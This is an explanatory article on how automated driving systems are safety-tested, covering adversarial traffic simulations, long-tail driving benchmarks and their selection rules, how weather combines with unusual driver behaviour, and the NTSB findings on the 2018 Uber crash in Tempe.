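The laps revealed three faults that the researchers had not set out to find. Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. In a roundabout, it relied on its right of way and did not respond to an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. In another roundabout, it planned a new path around an encroaching car and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the last fault after the researchers reported it.

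Autoware got stuck only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Liu and colleagues designed the first part of the assessment on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They place test cases closer together where the risk is higher, and calculate their confidence in a pass from that spacing. A fault like this one, confined to a narrow range of positions, could fall between two cases and be missed, particularly if neither case looked risky.

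Getting stuck also doesn't raise the estimated crash rate, because Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the system got stuck or the simulation behaved abnormally. That makes sense for counting crashes, but a system that often blocked a roundabout could still have a low crash rate.

### What the tested system could see

A test can reveal a sensing failure only if the system has to sense something. In the study by O'Kelly and colleagues, one driving system relied mainly on simulated lidar and the other also received simulated camera images, so either could fail by misreading its input. But the researchers varied only the vehicles' positions, directions and speeds and how people drove, so they did not test whether dangerous driving was harder to handle in fog.

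In the Michigan tests, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true position and movement of every other road user, so it did not have to detect them. They did the same when they put Autoware in a real car at Mcity. The car's engine, brakes and steering were real, but the surrounding traffic was virtual, so lidar could not detect it.

| Test | Information about other road users | Failures that could appear |
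|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues, simulation | Simulated lidar, with camera images for one system | Sensing, prediction and planning |
| Autoware, simulation | True positions and movements | Prediction and planning |
| Autoware, real car with virtual traffic | True positions and movements | Prediction, planning and control of the car |
| Tesla, real car with dummies | The car's own sensors | All of these, in ten cases |

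The perfect information makes Autoware's failures easier to diagnose. It had the pedestrian's exact position and still braked late, so a better camera would not have prevented the collision. But its crash rate also excludes crashes caused by failures of perception, while the human crash rate includes drivers who were not looking. With real sensors, Autoware would probably have compared even worse with human drivers.

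The Tesla tests came closer to normal driving. A Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, using only its own sensors, approached at 20 mph while a low robotic platform carried either a dummy car turning left across the Tesla's path or a dummy child stepping into the road. The Tesla avoided a collision in all five cases of each kind. Even if the cases had been a random sample, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Liu and colleagues presented these runs as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment of the car.

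The Mcity equipment also lets testers draw virtual vehicles into the images from a real car's camera. The perception software then has to find them, although they may look cleaner than real vehicles. This would not test lidar or radar unless the tester also altered the data from those sensors.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The main objection to hostile traffic is that it can force any system to crash. For example, a simulated truck can swerve into a car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side. The car could not have avoided the crash, so a developer learns nothing useful from the result.

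O'Kelly and colleagues chose not to assign blame for crashes. They point out that even a simple rule such as "never run a red light" has exceptions, for example when a truck is about to hit the car from behind. Their method instead gives very little weight to a bizarre attack, because it is so improbable in ordinary traffic. This works well for estimating an overall crash rate, but it is less helpful to an engineer with a hundred simulated crashes to investigate, ninety of which no software could have prevented.

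The Michigan researchers remove impossible cases from the first part of their assessment. For each cut-in, they calculate the least braking that would avoid a collision. They then sort the cases using physical limits and the braking of human drivers in similar situations, drawing on a dataset with 11,701 cut-ins.

| Risk level of a cut-in | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Less than 0.27 m/s² |
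| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² |
| Infeasible | More than 7.06 m/s² |

The tests cover only the low, medium and high risk levels. Autoware's failures in those cases were physically avoidable, although a good human driver might also have failed in some of the high-risk ones.

*DynNPC* (2024), a framework for testing driving systems in simulation, lets the other vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the simulation, taking account of traffic signals and the ego vehicle's actions. In many earlier methods, a search program fixed the other vehicles' paths before the simulation began, so they ignored traffic lights and drove into the ego vehicle without trying to stop. A large share of the resulting violations revealed no fault in the ADS. DynNPC's developers separated violations caused by the ADS from those caused by other vehicles, and DynNPC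 found more ADS-caused violations than the five other methods they tested.

This separation saves engineers from investigating crashes that reveal little about their software, but a party that didn't cause a crash may still have been able to prevent it. During the track test at Mcity, a virtual car ran a red light and Autoware, which had a green light, slowed down but still hit it. The virtual car caused the crash, but Liu and colleagues thought that a more cautious manoeuvre by Autoware would have avoided it. A team that looked only at violations caused by the ADS could set aside a weakness that matters on real roads, where people run red lights.

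JAMA bases its pass mark on whether a modelled competent and careful driver would have avoided the crash, whoever caused it. In a motorway cut-in, this driver notices the danger once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 m sideways from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 G.

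Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s in the dry merge and the van is half a second, or 12.5 m, ahead when the modelled driver notices it. Assume for simplicity that the van holds its speed. If the van is 6 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, the modelled driver needs a gap of about 11 m to match its speed and avoids the crash, so an ADS that hits the van fails. If the van is 10 m/s slower, the driver needs about 21 m and hits it, so JAMA would not count a collision by the ADS as a failure to meet the standard.

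A fixed model gives testers a clear boundary and prevents a developer from dismissing every difficult cut-in as unfair, but it only covers what happens once the cut-in begins. Several seconds earlier, a good driver might have noticed that the van was running out of slip road and eased off, making the collision easy to avoid. The Driving Intelligence Test can detect such foresight because it covers whole laps. A system that leaves more room, or spends less time in other drivers' blind spots, will meet fewer emergencies and have a lower crash rate.

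### What dry roads and perfect information hide

The Michigan tests took place in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, and the braking limit of 7.06 m/s² assumes a dry road with a friction coefficient of about 0.72. On a very slippery wet road with a coefficient of 0.3, no car can brake harder than about 2.9 m/s². All the high-risk cut-ins and many of the medium-risk ones would then be impossible to avoid by braking. The most informative tests would be cut-ins with longer gaps, which count as low risk on a dry road.

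A planner can pass every cut-in test on a dry road and still rely on grip that it won't have in the rain. When the van cuts in 12.5 m ahead and 6 m/s slower, JAMA's driver has 1.5 m to spare on a dry road. On the slippery road, the same driver would need about 14 m and hit the van.

Late detection can use up the same margin. When a tester supplies the van's true position, the planner can respond to its sideways movement immediately. If spray or glare delayed detection by half a second, the ego vehicle would get 3 m closer before it began to respond, and would hit the van even with perfect grip.

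## What do long-tail driving benchmarks count as rare?

A few kinds of traffic situation, such as following another car or waiting at a red light, make up most driving. A very large number of other kinds each make up a tiny share. Engineers call these the long tail, after the shape of a chart that ranks situations by how often they happen. The term does not specify where the tail begins or which parts of it to collect, and datasets that use the term contain quite different kinds of driving.

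Xu, Lin and colleagues (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) searched Waymo's recordings for 11 categories of situation, from roadworks to cyclists losing control. For the German dataset KITScenes LongTail, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, 2026) looked for bad weather, road closures and accidents, and added kinds of driving that are uncommon in an older dataset. Huang, Liu and colleagues (*nuReasoning*, 2026) kept clips recorded by Motional, a driverless-car company, only if something unusual clearly changed what the ego vehicle did. For the interPlan benchmark, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, 2024) altered ordinary recorded scenes by adding obstacles, agents or new destinations.

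| Benchmark | Selection rule | Scenes | Conditions and behaviour | Type of test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Fits one of 11 categories and passes human review | 4,021 | Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories | Real recordings, open-loop | 4 to 10, for closeness to paths that people rated |
| KITScenes LongTail | Bad weather, closures, accidents and roadworks, plus driving that is uncommon in nuScenes | 1,000 | Conditions, along with manoeuvres by the ego vehicle | Real recordings, open-loop | 0 to 10, for closeness to good and bad reference paths |
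| nuReasoning | Something unusual changes what the ego vehicle does | 20,000 | Both, with a large share of work zones | Real recordings, open-loop | 0 to 100, for safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded drive |
| interPlan | Researchers edit an ordinary scene | 80 | 40 with an obstacle, 10 with jaywalkers, 30 lane changes | Simulation of real places, closed-loop | 0 to 100, for safety, progress, comfort and completed lane changes |

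The obstacles in interPlan are construction zones, crashed vehicles and parked vehicles, which are conditions because they do not move during the scenario. The jaywalkers, pedestrians who cross where they should not, are the clearest case of rare behaviour. The lane changes are hard because the researchers gave the ego vehicle a destination that requires them. In 9 of the 30 lane-change scenarios, all the surrounding drivers are assertive and brake only once the ego vehicle is fully in their lane. In another 12, some of the drivers may be assertive.

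### Does anyone select for weather?

WOD-E2E has 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, a "spotlight" category of hand-picked scenes and a category for everything else. None is specifically for weather, but two of the detailed criteria cover it. The pedestrian category includes people who are hard to see because of weather or because something blocks the view, and the debris category includes flooded roads. The criteria do not mention night.

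A drive through a snowstorm among well-behaved traffic would therefore match none of the specific criteria. It could still be included under "everything else", and one of the published examples shows a snowy road. But category scores, even if they existed, would not show a developer how well a system drives in snow.

The categories also mix conditions with behaviour. "Pedestrians" covers a person hidden by bad weather and a person who does something unexpected in plain sight. "Intersections" covers both limited visibility and drivers who break the rules at traffic lights. Counting the segments in each category would not show how many test sensing and how many test prediction.

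KITScenes LongTail is much closer to a test of rare conditions. Wagner and colleagues recorded for two years around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, and chose routes with many construction zones and intersections. They filtered the recordings for snow, heavy rain, closures and accidents, and looked for combinations such as heavy rain at night. The dataset also includes some rare behaviour, such as climate activists protesting on the road.

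One of nuReasoning's 13 types of unusual scene covers poor visibility, including fog, heavy rain, glare and darkness. Another covers surfaces such as ice and standing water. interPlan has no weather, and because it gives planners the positions of other road users directly, rain could not interfere with sensing even if it were simulated.

### How rare is the long tail?

Xu and colleagues say their scenes occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. They based this on recordings covering 6,391,012 miles. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 of those miles, or about 0.11%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the rules found.

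That figure is a share of distance, and it covers all the categories together. A 20-second segment at 36 mph is 0.2 miles long. If every segment were that long, a car would encounter one about every 620 miles, or every three days for a robotaxi driving 200 miles a day. Each particular situation is rarer. The figure also includes only what the rules could detect, so a strange event that matched no rule would count as ordinary driving.

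The same researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored highest by a wide margin, averaging about 93 for its top tenth. However, the instructions to Gemini defined rarity by complexity and risk as well as unusual features, so a busy junction that thousands of people cross every morning could score highly for being complicated. Like the rarity score in *TaCarla*, this one combines different things in a single number.

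Wagner and colleagues used nuScenes as their reference distribution. They ranked its scene types by frequency and treated the most common ones, up to a total of 80% of scenes, as ordinary. About 88% of nuScenes scenes take place by day, so night driving counts as long-tail. Straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres, so overtaking is long-tail too. Speeds in nuScenes reach only about 60 km/h, while many of the German recordings show overtaking and lane changes above 100 km/h.

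Overtaking a truck at 110 km/h is common on a German motorway but rare in nuScenes, which was recorded in city driving in Boston and Singapore. Counting it as rare still makes sense when testing a model trained on nuScenes, because the training data contains few examples of it. However, when the ego vehicle overtakes, the case fits neither rare conditions nor rare behaviour, because the unusual action is the ego vehicle's own.

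Most of the clips selected for nuReasoning are only moderately unusual. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the difficulty of more than 100,000 30-second clips from 1 to 10, after engineers had filtered them. Experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 81.72% of them. In the final dataset, 81.3% of clips score 5 or 6, meaning that the ego vehicle had to adjust to something but there was no immediate danger. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10, the range for an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard. Huang and colleagues warn that these proportions do not represent everyday driving.

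### Hazards that the recorded driver missed

A clip qualifies under the nuReasoning rule if an unusual element made the ego vehicle brake, yield, change lane, hesitate or react in some other way. A clip gets a low score and is left out if the car simply drove past the unusual element, such as a deer standing in a distant field. Every clip that qualifies therefore contains a decision for a planner to make.

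But the rule relies on the recorded driver, human or automated, to notice the hazard. Suppose a child is about to run out from between two parked cars but happens to wait while the ego vehicle passes at full speed. The car's motion did not change, so the clip should score below 5 and never reach a human reviewer, even though a safety team would want it more than most clips.

The rule also leaves out cases where the right response is to do nothing. If a plastic bag blows across the road and the recorded car ignores it, the rule will likely exclude the clip. A system that brakes hard for plastic bags could therefore still do well on the benchmark.

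Lasting conditions are also at a disadvantage. A driver who slowed down when fog set in ten minutes ago may hold a steady speed throughout a 30-second clip. Under Gemini's instructions, keeping a larger safety margin counts as a response, but it is hard to tell from 30 seconds of front-camera video whether 60 km/h is cautious or normal on that road. A response to a sudden cut-in is much easier to see, so the rule probably selects rare behaviour more readily than steady rain.

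A hazard the driver missed can still get into the dataset if the driver reacted to something else, such as a row of cones. Its labels may then be misleading, because Gemini drafted the explanation for each driving decision under instructions to treat the recorded path as correct. If a traffic light appeared to conflict with that path, Gemini had to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path. Two experts then reviewed each explanation and corrected the errors they found.

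The planning score also favours the recorded path:

Score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2K + 0.5H)

C is 1 if the planned path causes no collision, and D is 1 if it stays on the road. P is progress along the route, K is comfort, and H is similarity to the recorded drive. H is 1 if the car's planned and recorded positions after five seconds are within 1 m of each other, and it falls to 0 when they are 8 m apart.

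If the recorded car passes the child at a steady 10 m/s and covers 50 m in five seconds, a planner that repeats the driver's mistake scores 100 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. A more careful planner that brakes smoothly and stops after 25 m scores 35, because it gets half the points for progress, all the points for comfort and none for similarity.

WOD-E2E is less exposed to this problem because trained raters judge several possible paths and can prefer one the car did not take. Even so, they place the critical moment at a point where the car has already begun to respond, and there is no such point for a hazard that nobody noticed.

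Researchers can also select scenes in which a planner fails. Hallgarten and colleagues ran PDM-Closed, the strongest planner in their comparison, on a set of ordinary scenes called Val14 and found 51 where it scored below 60%. In 20 of them, the simulation had started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear too late to avoid. In another 8, simulated drivers did unrealistic things such as running red lights, and 13 were basic driving scenes that the planner handled badly. The remaining 10 were collisions, 6 with pedestrians and 4 at merges, in which the simulated road users did not react properly to the ego vehicle. Because this method found so few useful scenes, the researchers built their own.

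### Work zones

All four benchmarks include work zones by name, but what the work zones contain differs. In WOD-E2E, the category includes closures that change the route, damaged surfaces and uniformed people directing traffic, including flaggers, who are hard to classify as either a condition or behaviour. In interPlan, traffic cones block the lane and nobody directs the traffic. A planner can pass by steering around cones whose positions it already knows, without having to read a temporary sign or obey a person.

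The work-zone category in nuReasoning includes lane shifts, detours, workers, maintenance vehicles and temporary layouts that are not on the map. The instructions given to Gemini list a person directing traffic under a separate type, for faulty or unusual traffic control, though a clip can have more than one type. Huang and colleagues attribute the large share of work zones to how common and varied they are in the recordings. The selection rule probably also contributes, because a closed lane usually makes drivers change what they are doing.

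To see how much this imbalance matters, Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20% of the training data and left the test clips unchanged. Their best model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. They suggest that the variety of work zones helps a model to learn, but the limit also reduced the total amount of training data. The test clips have about the same mix of types as the full training set, so a model trained on fewer work zones would be expected to do worse on them.

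### Results by category

Among the published results, interPlan's show most clearly how unevenly a planner can perform. IDM follows the centre of its lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed does much the same but also considers paths slightly to either side. GameFormer, DTPP and PDM-Open are learned planners, trained only on ordinary driving. The lane-change column in the table averages the scores for light, medium and heavy traffic.

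| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Construction | Accident | Jaywalker | Parked car, room in lane | Parked car, oncoming lane needed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 |
| IDM | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| GameFormer | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| DTPP | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 37 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 28 |

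IDM scores 0 for every kind of obstacle because it stops behind the obstacle and stays there. IDM does better than PDM-Closed with jaywalkers. PDM-Closed checks its possible paths only 2 seconds ahead, and in two scenarios a collision was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within that range. In another scenario, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

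The lane-change scores are misleading on their own. PDM-Closed and IDM both scored above 60 without ever reaching the required lane, because they drove safely and comfortably in the wrong one. A version of IDM with a rule for changing lanes reached the required lane in 52% of cases, but avoided collisions in only 80%.

Hallgarten and colleagues also combined PDM-Closed with a language model that chose between options such as overtaking and waiting. This raised the overall score from 42 to 53 with Llama-7B, a small model now several generations old, but lowered it to 40 with GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 version had the best score in construction zones, at 52. Each type has only ten scenarios, so one scenario can account for a 10-point difference in the score for that type.

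WOD-E2E's results are harder to interpret. Raters gave three paths in each scene a score of up to 10, deducting 2 points for a safety, legal or reaction-time problem and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets a path's full score if it stays close enough to that path. At 11 m/s or more, that means within 1.8 m sideways and 7.2 m lengthwise after five seconds. Beyond that, the score drops quickly, so a model that exceeds the allowed distance by 20% on a path worth 10 gets 6.3. But the score can't go below 4, so a car that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets 4.

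The six systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail all score between 7.54 and 7.99. The researchers report no scores by category, so readers can't tell whether one system handles debris poorly while another with the same total handles cut-ins poorly.

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 scored highest on KITScenes LongTail, with 5.06 out of 10. A score of 4 typically means a reasonable path that ignores the driving instruction. Wagner and colleagues conclude that models that write out their reasoning before driving cope better with unusual scenes. Three of the four such driving models beat the conventional ones, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below the older end-to-end model UniAD at 3.29.

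Across ten models, the planned path fully matched the actions the model had just written in only 3% to 50% of scenes. When the researchers used a simple model of the car's motion to convert the written actions into a path, 8 of the 10 models improved, and AutoVLA's score rose to 3.90. In those models, some of the failures came from turning a sensible decision into a path rather than from misunderstanding the scene.

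### Does the choice of scenes change the ranking?

Val14 and interPlan allow the most controlled comparison, because the same planners were tested on both in the same simulator with the same training. GameFormer scored 75 to PDM-Open's 54 on Val14's ordinary scenes, but 11 to PDM-Open's 25 on interPlan. PDM-Open's lead on interPlan does not entirely reflect better driving, since it takes no account of surrounding vehicles and got past one parked car only because it failed to follow a curve. The two benchmarks also differ in scoring, as interPlan gives 0 to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

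The ranking of planners on interPlan also depends on its mix of scenes. PDM-Closed leads IDM overall, but IDM leads by 18 points in scenes with jaywalkers. If those scenes made up more than about 45% of the benchmark and the other types kept their relative proportions, IDM would come first.

No two of the long-tail benchmarks can be compared as cleanly. Three systems have results on both KITScenes LongTail and nuReasoning, and their ranking on one is reversed on the other.

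| System | KITScenes LongTail, out of 10 | nuReasoning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 50.45 |
| UniAD | 3.29 | 55.65 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 59.05 |

The difference in results may come from training as well as from the selection rules. Wagner and colleagues tested all three systems without training them on the German data. Huang and colleagues trained UniAD and AutoVLA on nuReasoning, but did not train Alpamayo 1.5 on it. On nuReasoning, the three had similar results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They differed much more in similarity to the recorded drive, with Alpamayo 1.5 scoring 34 and the others about 49 and 50. UniAD and AutoVLA had been trained to imitate Motional's recordings, and that similarity carries half the weight in the part of the score that remains after the safety checks.

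## What happens when rare conditions and unusual behaviour coincide?

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million km, 1% of it in heavy rain, and another driver suddenly cuts in once every 10,000 km. A cut-in ends in a crash 1 time in 1,000 on a dry road and 1 time in 5 in heavy rain. The table shows the results if cut-ins are equally frequent in all weather and if they are half as frequent in heavy rain. All the figures are invented.

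| | Distance | Cut-ins, same rate in rain | Crashes | Cut-ins, half the rate in rain | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99 million km | 9,900 | 9.9 | 9,900 | 9.9 |
| Heavy rain | 1 million km | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Share in rain | 1% | 1% | 67% | 0.5% | 50% |

In the first case, about two-thirds of the crashes happen in 1% of the driving. A team that tests the car in heavy rain among well-behaved traffic won't see any of these crashes, because nobody cuts in. A team that stages 100 cut-ins on a dry track has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. Even if the teams combined their results, they would not find the 1 in 5 chance of a crash when a car cuts in during heavy rain.

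A team that stages cut-ins on a soaked track under artificial rain needs only 14 of them for a 95% chance of at least one crash. On the road, a cut-in in heavy rain happens about once per million km, so the fleet would have to drive about 14 million km to encounter that many.

### Drivers change their behaviour in bad weather

In the second case, rain accounts for only half of the crashes, because drivers cut in less often in the rain. An analyst who multiplied the share of distance in heavy rain by the overall frequency of cut-ins would expect about 100 wet cut-ins, twice the true number. This multiplication works only if the weather and the behaviour are independent. Otherwise the analyst needs the frequency of cut-ins in heavy rain, which is p(b|e) in the formula for expected failures.

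This mistake can't be detected from the overall figures, because the fleet records 9,950 cut-ins instead of 10,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If poor visibility made drivers cut in twice as often in heavy rain, there would be 40 wet crashes, or 80% of the total.

Real drivers change their behaviour in snow. *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions* cites naturalistic data, recorded during people's everyday driving, in which average speeds were about 15% to 30% lower in snow than on dry roads. It also cites measurements of time headway, the time a car takes to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. Average headway rose from 1.5–2.0 seconds on dry roads to 2.5–4.0 seconds in snow. A driver who goes from 100 km/h with a headway of 1.75 seconds to 80 km/h with a headway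 of 3 seconds increases the gap from 49 m to 67 m.

*Investigating Combined Impact of Adverse Road-Weather Conditions and Heavy Vehicles* used video from a junction in Waterloo, Ontario, and found that speeds in free-flowing traffic were up to 23% lower on a snowy road. *Analysis of Car-Following Behaviors under Different Conditions on the Entrance Section* found that average headways at the entrance to a tunnel in Shanghai were longer in rain than in fair weather, whether traffic was free-flowing, congested or jammed.

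Fog may instead lead drivers to follow more closely. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* cites work by Broughton and colleagues in which the average distance to the car ahead was 19% shorter in light fog and 33% shorter in dense fog than in sunshine. Drivers may stay close to keep the car ahead in sight. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to all bad weather.

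None of these studies counted sudden cut-ins. Longer gaps might make them rarer, because merging drivers have more room, or more common, because more drivers would change lanes. A team would have to count cut-ins in the rain to find out. If the true rate is one per 20,000 km, a million kilometres of driving in heavy rain would give about 50 cut-ins, with a standard error of about 14%. Collecting that much data in heavy rain would take 100 million km of ordinary driving.

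### OpenPilot in sun and rain

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) varied weather and behaviour together in an early test, reported in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They assessed OpenPilot, a motorway driver-assistance system from Comma AI that requires human supervision. The results are for the 2019 software, so they do not show how well OpenPilot drives now.

The researchers ran OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator among five other vehicles, on about 1 km of motorway with a bend in the middle. They described each simulation, which lasted up to 10 seconds, with 426 numbers. Of these, 404 controlled how the other drivers behaved, 18 set the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and 4 set the weather (the height of the sun, cloud cover, water on the ground and rain). OpenPilot had to find the road and the other vehicles in simulated camera images.

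Norden and colleagues counted a simulation as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which included crashes. Their program ran a batch of simulations, discarded the safest ones and replaced them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It repeated this in stages, each with a stricter threshold for danger. Multiplying the shares of simulations that reached the threshold at each stage gave the probability of failure. For example, if one in ten simulations reached the threshold at each of four stages, the probability of failure would be 1 in 10,000.

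They then trained a model on the failures to generate more of them, and used importance sampling to correct for their frequency. The method needed about one hundredth as many simulations as ordinary sampling for the same precision.

OpenPilot failed in roughly 1 of every 10,000 simulations. Each simulation covered about 200 m (10 seconds at about 20 m/s), so this was about one failure every 2,000 km, or 1,250 miles.

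The failures fell into four groups, each combining either direct sunlight or rain with either a small or a large difference in speed between the vehicles. Small differences led to glancing collisions, and large differences led to violent ones. In one crash in the rain, OpenPilot misjudged the edges of its lane. Under the researchers' model of weather and traffic, a typical failure in rain was about twice as likely as one in direct sunlight.

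One of the sunlight crashes involved both sensing and planning. OpenPilot detected the car ahead until the sun blinded its camera. The perception software then correctly assigned high uncertainty to the car's position, but its best estimate had moved much too far forward. The planner relied on that estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues argue that engineers could not have found this failure by examining either component alone.

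The failure rate depends on the simulated weather and traffic. Norden and colleagues did not link the two, so their simulated drivers were no more careful in the rain. Under their published settings, rain falls in about 42% of simulations. Where rain falls 5% of the time, with the same mix of light and heavy rain, it would contribute about an eighth as much to the failure rate.

The simulated car had no radar, although most cars with OpenPilot did, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes. The simulation's settings also did not include tyre grip, so rain could cause failures only by changing the camera image.

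### How much does each one contribute?

Sorting failures by weather does not prove that the weather caused them. A tester could check by rerunning each crash scenario twice, once with the same traffic in clear weather and once with ordinary traffic in the same weather. If the crash disappears both times, it needed both the weather and the unusual behaviour. Norden and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

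A more recent search roughly indicates how much conditions and behaviour each contribute. *EpiTESTER* (Lu, Ali and Yue, 2023) tested Interfuser, an end-to-end driving model, in four simulated settings. It varied two weather parameters (the height of the sun and the density of fog) and eight parameters for a pedestrian and another vehicle. The search program repeatedly combined and altered the scenarios that brought the car closest to hitting something.

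Lu and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 simulated scenarios in which the car came within 5 m of another object, and used it to determine which parameters the program should change most often. In all four settings, the network tended to give the pedestrian and vehicle parameters more weight than the weather. The other vehicle's initial sideways distance from the car had the highest weight, close to the maximum of 1.

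These weights do not measure shares of crashes. The program scored scenarios by distance, which starting positions directly affect, and the pedestrian always started within 10 m of the car in each direction. The search also left out rain and slippery roads. Lu and colleagues expect weather to matter more on motorways, where cars travel faster and need longer to brake.

### Adding bad weather to a traffic test

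JAMA's framework, a guideline for developers, recommends testing difficult traffic together with poor sensing or grip. A tester starts with a traffic scenario, such as a cut-in, then adds a disturbance to sensing, such as rain that weakens the lidar signal, or to grip, such as a wet surface. To pass, the ADS must still avoid a collision in every reasonably foreseeable case where the competent and careful driver could.

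This approach could expose the fault in the worked example, but it does not measure how often such combinations occur. A team still needs p(b|e) to estimate the risk.

The number of tests also grows quickly. Combining all 58 of JAMA's vehicle scenarios with, say, 10 sensing disturbances and 3 levels of grip would make 1,740 combinations. Testing each one with five gaps and five speeds for the other vehicle would bring the total to 43,500, and every further parameter with five values would multiply it by five. JAMA reduces the number by treating disturbances that share a physical mechanism as interchangeable.

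In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) also warn of this "curse of dimensionality", but their experiments show that simplifying a scenario can change the result.

The researchers simulated 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways, each with ten different starting gaps. They used both the recorded movements and simplified versions of them. One simplified version, similar to that in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, kept the forward speed of the vehicle cutting in constant. The choice of parameters significantly affected whether modelled drivers passed or failed. For example, a van that cuts in and then brakes is less dangerous in a simulation that leaves out the braking.

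Many researchers limit the number of parameters by varying only the traffic. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, list at least 15 of 32 studies as varying only moving objects. This count may be slightly too high, because it includes a study by Norden and colleagues that also varied the weather.

Fixing the weather in a safety test can exclude conditions in which a substantial share of crashes happen. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) used 143 crashes between passenger vehicles to design a simulated test. The researchers took the most common value in each category, so the test was set in clear weather and daylight on a dry road. Of the 143 crashes, 24 (about 17%) had happened in rain, fog or snow, and the search could not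 find failures that occur only in those conditions.

### Testing every pair

Pairwise test design is a compromise between testing every combination and testing one parameter at a time. The tester gives each parameter a few values, then chooses a set of tests in which every pair of values from two different parameters occurs at least once.

Suppose the tester runs the merge with the van using three values each for the rain, the light, the gap and the van's speed relative to the car's. There are 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of values from any two of these factors.

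| Test | Rain | Light | Gap | Van's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Day | Long | Same |
| 2 | None | Low sun | Medium | Slightly slower |
| 3 | None | Night | Short | Much slower |
| 4 | Moderate | Day | Medium | Much slower |
| 5 | Moderate | Low sun | Short | Same |
| 6 | Moderate | Night | Long | Slightly slower |
| 7 | Heavy | Day | Short | Slightly slower |
| 8 | Heavy | Low sun | Long | Much slower |
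| 9 | Heavy | Night | Medium | Same |

Testing every pair of parameter values instead of every full combination saves more tests as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

Test 7 combines heavy rain with a short gap, which separate rain and cut-in tests would miss. But if the car crashes only when the rain is heavy, the gap is short and the van is much slower, it will pass all nine tests. The table includes each pair from that combination but never all three together. For any three of the parameters, these tests cover only 9 of the 27 possible combinations. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 27 tests.

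Running each test once may not be enough either. If heavy rain and a short gap cause a crash 1 time in 5, as in the worked example, a single run of test 7 has an 80% chance of ending safely. Pairwise tests can also miss a fault that appears only at values between those tested, or one that depends on a parameter the tester never listed, such as how dirty the camera lens is.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, combined darkness with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle controlled by an automated driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

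Although it was dark, the road was dry and had street lighting, and the ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, that is roughly 110 m. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had designed the system so that it would not use emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the human operator to intervene. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. She began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

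The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's weak safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

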